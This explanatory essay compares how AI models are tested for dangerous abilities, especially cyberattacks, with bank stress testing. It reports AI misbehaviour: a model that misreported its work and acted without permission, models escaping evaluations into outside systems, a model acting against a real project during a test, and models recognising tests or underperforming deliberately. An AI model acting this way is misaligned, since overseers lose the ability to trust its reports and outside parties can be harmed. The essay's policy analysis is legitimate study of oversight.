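Even the number of attempts matters. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

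chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 15%, the model has a 15% chance of succeeding in one attempt and an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A patient attacker would probably try more than once. A developer that adds safeguards only when the chance exceeds 50% would add them after a ten-attempt test but not after a one-attempt test of the same model.

One successful run proves that a model can do a task under the test conditions, but a series of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has about a 7% chance of failing 12 times in a row. A developer that hopes for a low score can get one by making little effort to elicit the model's best performance, much as a bank can choose an optimistic equation. Developers can also elicit too little by accident.

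Evaluators must also decide whether to leave on the model's safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Testing without safeguards measures what the model could do if someone got around them, while leaving them on comes closer to measuring what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

### The UK institute's hardest network test

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the government's science department. On December 1, 2026, it published results for three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The main account is the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

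The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the AI Security Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for models to find, but they did not do so here. According to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route on their own.

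| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts, though 12 successes do not prove that it would always succeed. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, is harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

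Some test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended, but no login details. The institute says this amounted to starting with a foothold inside the network. The next version will test separately how well models get in from outside and how well they move around inside.

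Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in. The institute calls the results a floor on the models' abilities. The results don't show whether either model could avoid detection on a defended network, or what the public version would do with its safeguards on.

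Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000 at the median cost, whereas the range took five months to design, build and secure. As with a supervisor's stress-test model, most of the cost comes before the first result. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. When models solve the range every time, the institute can compare them only on speed and cost, so it may need a harder range sooner than it expected.

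The institute plans to test other developers' models on the range. The results so far compare only three OpenAI models, so they can't be used to rank developers.

### Who acted on the UK result

The institute picked the threat, designed the test, ran it, graded it and published the result. But it relied on OpenAI to provide the model, and it has no legal power to block a release. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, can enforce both its data requests and its results.

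The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to Constantin. OpenAI published its own report on the model on November 17, and the institute's results followed two weeks later. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The government's test was early enough to have influenced these decisions, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

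OpenAI had also written the threshold that the institute used to judge the results. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the top rating for cyber ability, "Critical", if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The institute judged that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly on the second criterion.

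GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has two assessments, one from its developer and one from a government. Large US banks also have two stress-test results, but only the supervisor's sets their capital requirement. For GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, the developer decided on release and safeguards, based on its own threshold. In the government's most visible response, the National Cyber Security Centre publicly told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand attacks.

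### The US agreements with five developers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release and other joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

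The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. All five agreements depend on the developers' consent, so CAISI, like IMF staff, has to negotiate access.

A government can test some models without an agreement with the developer because anyone can download them. CAISI did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It chose the tests, ran them on its own systems and published a comparison with American models. This is similar to an IMF test based on a bank's published accounts, although a downloaded model gives the evaluator far more to work with.

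President Trump opened a second US route for testing on June 2, 2026, when he signed an executive order on advanced AI. Developers can volunteer their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. By comparison, the ECB's checks on banks take several months, and a full Bank of England test takes 11 months.

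The administration did not publish the review framework at first, so outsiders could not easily tell who would pick the threats or set the pass mark. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Companies that release their models for download were unsure whether they could submit them, according to Fortune (2026), and some feared that customers would switch to closed models that seemed to have government approval.

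The framework reportedly requires secure storage and detailed access logs for a model under review, and limits access by the developer's own staff. Developers often use new models internally for some time before selling them. These rules could reduce the risk from that internal use, which a test just before public release would miss.

### What developers test themselves

Most large developers have a written safety framework that lists the dangers they watch for and the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They test each major new model against this framework and publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. They usually perform all six tasks themselves, although they may invite outsiders to do some of them.

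One of OpenAI's tests measures how often a model refuses forbidden cyber requests when users try to trick it into helping. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Performance on OpenAI's set of requests improved a lot, but the absolute figure is less informative because it depends on what is in the set. OpenAI also checks new models against tricks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. Suppose half of a test set consists of tricks the developer already knows, and the model refuses 99% of those but only 84% of new ones. Its average would be 91.5%, but an attacker with a new trick would succeed 16% of the time. Another developer with a weaker model could report 95% on an easier set.

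Outside firms provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's own sets of challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a set based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The three tests of these two models differ widely in how much change they show.

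| | OpenAI's refusal test | Irregular's challenges | UK institute's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether safeguards hold | Hacking ability on separate challenges | Ability to carry out a whole attack |
| Who designed it | OpenAI | Irregular | The institute, with SpecterOps |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | Irregular, working with OpenAI | The institute |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused 59% | Solved 15% | Solved no runs |
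| GPT-6 Astra | Refused 91.5% | Solved 38% | Solved every completed run |
| Who decided on release | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The results are consistent with one another. The first test measures protection and the other two measure ability, so a model can improve on all three and still be more dangerous if its safeguards fail. The two ability tests also differ in difficulty. Scores rise gradually on a test with challenges at many levels, while the success rate on a single hard task can jump from zero to 100% once a model reaches the necessary level.

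Developers sometimes act on bad test results even when doing so hurts their business. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release because it had become worse in two respects. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for permission. OpenAI itself found the problem, judged it serious enough and decided to cancel the release. A developer that decided to release the model anyway could have kept the finding to itself, unless a rule required it to report the result.

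Testing an AI model can also cause real damage if a model that is practising attacks gets out of the test environment. Bank stress tests don't carry this risk because they only calculate hypothetical losses. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Whoever runs such a test therefore needs the skills to contain the model as well as to measure it.

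### How far do the rules fix the method?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to reduce serious risks. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show they meet these requirements. Meta declined to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

The code's safety chapter is fairly specific about the subjects that developers must cover. Every signatory has to assess four risks:

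- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

The developer must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Independent outside evaluators normally have to take part, but not if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

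California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

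Neither the EU code nor the California law comes close to the level of detail in the EBA's rulebook.

| | EBA stress test | EU code of practice | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | One scenario for all banks | Four required risks; developers write their own scenarios | A definition of catastrophic risk |
| Method | Detailed rules for each type of loss and income | General standards for rigour and elicitation; developers choose the tests | Developers describe their own method |
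| Reporting | The same spreadsheets for every bank | Required topics, but no common measures | Required topics, but no common measures |
| Limits on optimism | Numerical caps and floors | Safety margins that developers set | None |
| Level that calls for action | Supervisors decide | Developers define acceptable risk | Developers define thresholds |

Under the EU code, for example, one developer could measure cyber risk with 200 short puzzles and another with 12 attempts on a simulated network. Both might meet the standard, but their scores could not be compared directly. Banks in the EBA's stress test also use different models, but they all report results in the same unit.

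An AI counterpart to the EBA's numerical caps might be a minimum amount of time or number of attempts for each test. The Zero Energy results show how much such a minimum could matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours, so at least six runs took that long or longer. With a 40-hour limit, those six would have counted as failures, and the reported success rate would have been at most 45%.

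The right limit would also change faster than in banking. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's median time. A 40-hour rule that was much too short for one model might be more than enough for the next. Developers could also meet an outdated rule without testing much.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to set up four layers of oversight (Mascellino).

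The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls separately. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three.

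The accord originally had no deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim for the board committees to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

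Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The existing deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because the auditor may arrive a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. This could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but less so if each company writes its own and the auditor only confirms that the company followed it.

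Under the accord, the auditor has to judge whether the company's controls work, but doesn't have to measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose one control is to test each new model for hacking ability and have a senior manager sign off the result. An auditor could confirm that the company ran every test and the manager signed every form, even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything. The European Court of Auditors found a similar gap in the EBA's checks on banks.

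The company also hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board. In the EBA's test, the people who challenge a bank's figures work for its supervisor. A hired auditor can still be rigorous, as many are with company accounts, but accounting auditors work to common standards and face legal penalties for serious failures. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes self-policing as one of the accord's basic terms.

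The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. The accord and the CAISI agreements don't cover the same set of companies. Microsoft has a CAISI testing agreement but isn't among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but aren't among the five developers that CAISI named in its announcements.

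### The European Commission's power to test

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the developer has not supplied enough information to judge whether it complies. The office can also do so to investigate serious risks at EU level, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

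The European Commission can demand access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw the model.

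These powers go well beyond those of the UK institute or CAISI. A developer can decline a testing agreement with CAISI, but it can't lawfully refuse a valid request from the Commission. According to PPC Land, the Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to the company's Mythos model, before the powers took effect.

A legal power doesn't by itself produce a testing programme, though. The Act sets no yearly timetable or common test, and an investigation needs staff who can elicit a model's abilities. Legal powers can also go unused, as the EBA's had in the bank stress test by the time of the 2019 audit.

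### An outside review of a developer's risk report

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that one of its models would secretly act against the people using it and contribute to a catastrophe. The company concluded that the models it had deployed that summer posed a very low but not negligible risk. The evidence included tests of the models' behaviour and limits on their ability to hide what they were doing.

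METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and published its own assessment. It agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review can find a weakness that a test score would not reveal, such as a conclusion that depends on an untested assumption. Readers could also compare the two documents, whereas the ECB's exchanges with a bank are confidential and outsiders see only the final figures.

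Anthropic chose the threat, wrote the case and supplied most of the evidence, so METR's review resembles a supervisor's challenge to a bank's submission. But METR could not compel Anthropic to provide more data or replace Anthropic's conclusion with its own. If METR had rated the risk as high, Anthropic could have published both views and kept using the model.

METR has also investigated a failure after the event. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, its account of an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a link to a separate METR report of the same date. An investigation like this can show which controls failed, but only after the harm has happened.

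### The closest banking designs

None of these arrangements matches a stress-test design exactly. The table pairs each with its nearest equivalent and lists the parts it lacks.

| AI arrangement | Closest banking design | Missing parts |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's own tests | Federal Reserve's top-down test | Legal right to the model, fixed timetable, results for all major developers, formal consequence |
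| CAISI agreements and voluntary US review | IMF assessment, with access by agreement | Compulsory assessment of the most important cases, regular published reports on method and results |
| Developer's tests under its own framework | Bank's internal stress test | Common scenario and regular challenge by a supervisor |
| Developer's tests under the EU code | EBA's constrained bottom-up test | Common tests and measures, numerical limits, official benchmarks |
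| Disclosure under California law | US banks' published summaries of their own tests | Common scenario, supervisor's result for the same model |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Audit that a bank commissions of its own controls | Common audit standard, legal duties, date for finishing |
| European Commission's evaluation power | EBA's powers to request information and join inspections | Regular testing programme, common test |
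| METR's review of Anthropic's report | ECB's quality assurance | Power to demand data, power to change the result, coverage of all developers |

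## Should AI safety institutes run their own tests or check those of developers?

An AI safety institute can run its own tests of a model, as the UK institute did on its Zero Energy network, or check the developer's tests. Several writers have looked to bank stress tests for guidance on this choice. Some of the banking practices they rely on have since changed, and AI models differ from banks in ways that weaken some of the lessons.

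### Why the 2009 test could be strict

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, Kathryn Judge describes a mainly top-down system but also values banks' own tests as separate evidence of how well the banks manage risk. By the same reasoning, an AI institute that runs its own tests should still read the developer's, because careless testing is a sign that the developer manages risk carelessly.

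Judge attributes much of the 2009 test's credibility to the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury, which could use it to recapitalise banks that failed to raise enough from investors. Judge argues that regulators hesitate to publish bad news when they can't contain the consequences, and that this funding freed them to be strict. Camara and colleagues suggested a similar link between rescue funds and more candid testing in Europe.

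An AI institute could also be reluctant to publish what it finds. Suppose it finds that a model already on sale can break into hospital networks. Publishing the finding would warn hospitals but also tell attackers which model to use. Officials could publish more freely if the developer had agreed in advance to restrict the model after such a result and to help hospitals repair their systems before the finding was published.

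The parallel isn't exact, because bad news can itself bring down a bank by scaring its depositors, whereas a test report doesn't make a model more capable. But in both cases, a tester with no plan for handling a bad result has a reason not to search thoroughly for one.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws lessons from Judge's study and seven others, on fields from civil aviation to pharmaceuticals. It groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity, as fields where testing may serve more to inform people about risk than to trigger enforcement. That description fits the IMF's tests much better than the Federal Reserve's, whose results normally feed into a binding capital requirement. Microsoft also develops AI models, so it has an interest in tests that don't lead to enforcement.

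The experts Microsoft consulted also agreed that early design choices are hard to undo. The US record supports them, since OFHEO never updated its published model, and the Federal Reserve began to fully open its models only when threatened with a lawsuit.

### Secrecy, independence and who pays

Another argument from banking is that AI evaluators should be as independent as a central bank and should keep their tests secret, so that developers can't build models to pass them. On this view, developers also shouldn't pay the people who judge their models, because before the 2008 crisis issuers paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities.

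The argument for secrecy relies on the claims that the Federal Reserve keeps its stress test models private and that banks haven't substantially gamed the tests. The first claim is out of date. A Federal Reserve memo of October 2025 proposed publishing each model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its limitations and the alternatives staff had considered. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the new disclosure process in September.

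The second claim was always stronger for the United States than for Europe. Large American banks sometimes failed the test, as Citigroup did in 2014, so it was not a formality. But banks can still game a strict test to some extent. In Europe, Niepmann and Stebunovs found that banks' model changes lowered their projected losses, although Kok doubted that the data could support firm conclusions. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents the banks that would do the gaming, calls concerns about gaming open models "misplaced or significantly overstated". No US capital buffer yet depends on a model that has been through public comment, so there is little evidence for or against full disclosure.

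An AI institute has an easier choice than the Federal Reserve because it can publish its method and keep the tasks secret. It could announce how many attempts a model gets, how long each lasts and what counts as success, without revealing the layout of the simulated network. A developer that knew the layout could train its model to fail or refuse on that network alone, which would lower the score without making the model less dangerous. But if the institute runs its tests on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the tasks in its logs.

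The record on independence is mixed. OFHEO was weaker than the Federal Reserve and its test failed badly, but one of the main faults was an outdated model, which an independent agency can also have. Although the Federal Reserve is independent, banking groups used a lawsuit to press for changes to its test.

AI institutes start from a weaker position. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and the UK institute is part of the science department, so both answer to ministers or political appointees. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, warns that a government with direct power over releases could use that power for reasons other than safety. In June 2026, the US government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide after another company reported a way around its safeguards. According to Sexton, no systematic evaluation had shown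 that Fable 5 was riskier than other models, and the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

The strongest lesson comes from rating agencies. Before 2008, the firms that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and a few large firms supplied much of the business. The agencies also advised on how to build the securities, so the firms could design them to earn a high rating. A levy on all developers, with the institute choosing each evaluator, would reduce evaluators' financial dependence on the developers they assess, but a developer could still design its model around tests it had seen in advance.

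### The case for tests run by the institute

An institute has no model to sell, so it gains nothing from a low estimate of danger. It can also give every developer's model the same task under the same conditions, which would allow comparisons that the developers' own reports do not.

Institutes that run their own tests also keep the skills they need to judge other people's tests. An evaluator who has spent weeks getting models to use hacking tools will notice when a developer's report describes a feeble attempt to do the same. Government staff may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as how hostile states actually break into networks. Sexton notes that a government agency could use such classified information more easily than a private auditor could.

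The number of developers matters too. Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal for US federal rules in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. The review questions OpenAI's plan to build a network of private assessors. Governments usually use private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves. Khan argues that with about five leading developers, government-run assessment could be faster to set up and more independent.

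A rough calculation with invented figures supports this. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a thorough evaluation takes six people four weeks. The institute would need 480 person-weeks a year for the 20 evaluations, or about 11 people working 45 weeks each.

But the releases won't be evenly spaced. If three developers launched in the same month, the institute would need 18 evaluators at once. If it also tested 12 smaller updates or internal versions from each developer, at half the effort, it would need another 16 people over the year. These figures exclude the work of building the tests. Khan accepts that volume could grow like this and considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable.

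The main objection to institutes running their own tests is that governments lack the experts. Khan agrees that much of the relevant expertise is inside the developers, and that a government evaluator would have to hire people who have worked for them. Rules that speed up hiring would not close the pay gap between government and the developers. Staff moving back and forth between the institute and the companies would also create conflicts of interest, so the institute would need rules on which cases they may handle and how soon they may move from one to the other.

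Funding is also short. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. According to Khan, even with the larger budget, specialist staff and secure facilities for classified work would cost more than computing, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* takes a different solution from finance. US stockbrokers fund and belong to a regulatory body, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under government supervision. A similar body for AI could pay market salaries and borrow safety staff from developers to help write its audit rules. This would ease the shortage of experts, but developers would fund the body and hold seats on its board. Independent directors and a supervising agency would have to prevent the conflict of interest that damaged the rating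 agencies.

### The case for checking developers' tests

A developer has usually worked with its model for months before an outsider sees it. Its staff know which tools and instructions bring out the model's best performance, and they can compare versions from different stages of training. An institute that receives the model three weeks before release has to learn this quickly or ask the developer.

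Developers can also test models during training. This matters when a model is dangerous before release, for instance because staff already use it or a thief could copy it. OpenAI's proposal concedes that tests tied to a release may show governments too little of how abilities develop. An institute can't assign a team to every training run, but it could require developers to test at set points and report the results.

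Experience with bank stress tests suggests that the institute would have to specify more than the topics to be tested. It could also set minimum testing times and numbers of attempts, set the reporting format, demand full logs and question weak results, as the ECB does with banks' projections.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers also be required to publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. A developer that infers a model is safe because it fails hacking tasks would have to explain why the model could not carry out a real attack by another route, and show that its staff had tried hard enough to get the model to succeed at the tasks. If the defence were inadequate, development of a high-risk model would stop.

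This would put the burden of proof on the party with the most information. It would also help reviewers find the weak step in an argument, even when every reported score is correct. But the reviewers would still need enough skill to reject a plausible but flawed defence. Without it, they might have to leave the judgement to others, as the EBA's seven staff did with banks' models.

Checking developers' tests also gives developers a reason to maintain their own testing teams. In his October 2025 dissent, Barr predicted that a more routine supervisory test would lead banks to invest less in their own risk management and focus on the Federal Reserve's models. An AI developer might similarly prepare only for the institute's test if nothing else counted.

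The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a British research centre, recommends that supervisors and banks each build their own models and run their tests at the same time. The same arrangement in AI would use both the developer's early access and the institute's independence. It would also cost more than either design alone, and someone would have to decide what happens when the results differ.

### Running a test can cause harm

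Testing an AI model can put people outside the test at risk, unlike a bank stress test, which only simulates a recession. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access, one of Anthropic's models acted against a real software project outside the test. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted.

Models have also escaped from developers' own evaluations, so the incident doesn't settle who should run such tests. But it is a reason to avoid repeating dangerous tests unnecessarily. If each run independently had a 0.1% chance of an escape, 100 runs would have a 10% chance of at least one. If the developer and the institute each did 100 runs, the chance would rise to 18%.

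An institute can reduce the danger by cutting off internet access, as one did for Zero Energy, though this makes the test less realistic. It can also start from the developer's logs and repeat only the runs that would resolve a doubt. An institute that can't contain a model safely should not run the riskiest tests itself, however independent it is.

### Five differences between banks and AI models

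**AI tests have no common measure of danger.** Every bank's losses feed into one ratio, so a supervisor can add credit losses to trading losses and compare the resulting ratio with a minimum. Nobody can add a 38% score on hacking challenges to a result on biological weapons. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development.

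This makes a formula like the stress capital buffer much less appealing. It also means an institute can't rank developers by overall safety. There is still a narrower argument for a common test. If two models attempt the same network under suitable conditions, their results on that task are comparable, whatever those results leave out.

The Federal Reserve estimates its stress-test models from large numbers of past defaults. AI evaluators don't need such a record to find out whether an AI model can break into a network, because they can watch it try. But they do need past cases to estimate the harm that people or the model would cause with that ability, and they have few.

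The problem is worst for forecasts. Some developers look for an ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, as a warning sign. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can reliably predict how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one. If a developer tests every four months and the dangerous ability arrives two months after the warning sign, the same test may reveal both.

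Pooling data across firms therefore gives a supervisor less of an advantage in AI than in banking, though an institute that tests several developers' models still sees more cases than any one developer does. The warning about shared errors matters more in AI, because there is so little history to correct a mistaken test that relying on one official version would be risky.

Developers release new AI models every few months. A full Bank of England test takes 11 months, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. Long rounds of challenge and public comment would rarely finish in time. OFHEO's experience showed that an official test needs regular updates, and models' quick success on Zero Energy suggests that AI tests need them even more.

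Speed also makes deadlines important. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that this would weaken the rule most when CAISI had the most work, and suggests a short extension instead.

**Models may recognise a test.** A capable model might behave better when it detects a test, or deliberately perform below its ability, whereas a mortgage is no less likely to default because a supervisor is looking at it. When the UK institute replayed the July incident with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could be a real improvement, or it could partly reflect that suspicion.

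In banking, having the supervisor run the calculation instead of the bank removes one source of bias. Moving AI tests from the developer to an institute would not remove the bias that arises when a model recognises a test, because the same model takes part whoever runs it. The institute would need deeper access, such as to the model's recorded reasoning and earlier versions, which only the developer can provide. Secret and realistic tasks still help, since a model is less likely to recognise tasks it has never seen.

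**A bad AI evaluation often has no automatic consequence**, whereas a bad US stress test normally raises a bank's capital requirement. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their own response, but CAISI could not block a release. Khan considers this workable for most risks but weak for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo one. According to Khan, Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its evaluation.

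Developers have less at stake than banks and so less reason to game the test, which means the banking evidence on gaming may overstate the problem for now. That evidence would matter more if governments attached penalties to the results. Judge's point holds either way, because someone must be able to act on bad results, and a private assessor can't do so alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, private verifiers would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model.

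### One cyber test under three designs

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can break into a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. Its new model would succeed 70% of the time on a realistic network with the best available tools, but nobody knows this before the test. The three designs need different access and can fail at different points.

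| | Institute runs the test | Developer runs it under common rules | Developer runs it and institute adds a challenger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the institute needs | The model before release, with safeguards off, and advice on the best tools | The full method and logs, and proof of which version the developer tested | All of these, for fewer runs |
| Where error is most likely | Too little skill or time with this model | A convenient choice of network or tools | Weaknesses that both tests share |
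| What outsiders can compare | All models on the same network | Models only if developers use the same network | All models on the institute's part |

In the first design, the institute gives every model the same tools, which happen to suit another company's models better. The new model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts, or 45%, and misses the threshold. Glasserman and Li's condition of equal treatment has a similar weakness in banking, since identical rules can hide a relevant difference between banks. The institute could reduce the error by also testing each model with the set-up its developer recommends.

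In the second design, the developer uses the right tools and follows the rules on time and attempts. But it chooses the network, which has unusually few ways in. The model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. A reviewer could tell from the logs that the attempts were serious, but could not easily tell that the network was harder to break into than those of most real companies, especially if the reviewer had never built a network.

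In the third design, the institute starts with the developer's reported success rate of 30% and changes one thing at a time. It first repeats ten attempts on the developer's network with the developer's tools. Three succeed, so the developer appears to have reported its result honestly. The institute then uses the same tools on its own network, where seven of ten attempts succeed. If the true rate there were also 30%, seven or more successes would happen only about 1% of the time. The change of network probably explains the gap, and the institute and developer can discuss which network is closer to a real target.

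A very small challenger test would not have been enough. If the true success rate were 30%, a model would still succeed at least twice in three attempts 22% of the time, so the developer could reasonably blame chance. The 20 extra runs would cost about $3,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. The network would cost much more, but the institute could use it for every developer until models became too capable for it.

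If the institute's network is realistic, the higher success rate, 70%, should normally decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. The two sides should not average it with the 30%, because a genuine success proves that the model can do the task, whereas a bank's estimate of its losses can be wrong in either direction. The developer should still be able to challenge the 70%, because a set-up error or a leaked password can produce a false success.

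Even this test would miss some errors. Both networks might lack employees whom the model could trick into giving it access. The model might deliberately perform below its ability in both tests. The developer might also improve the model after the institute has finished, so that customers receive a version nobody outside the company has tested. The institute can deal with this last problem by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's files and requiring new runs after any substantial change.
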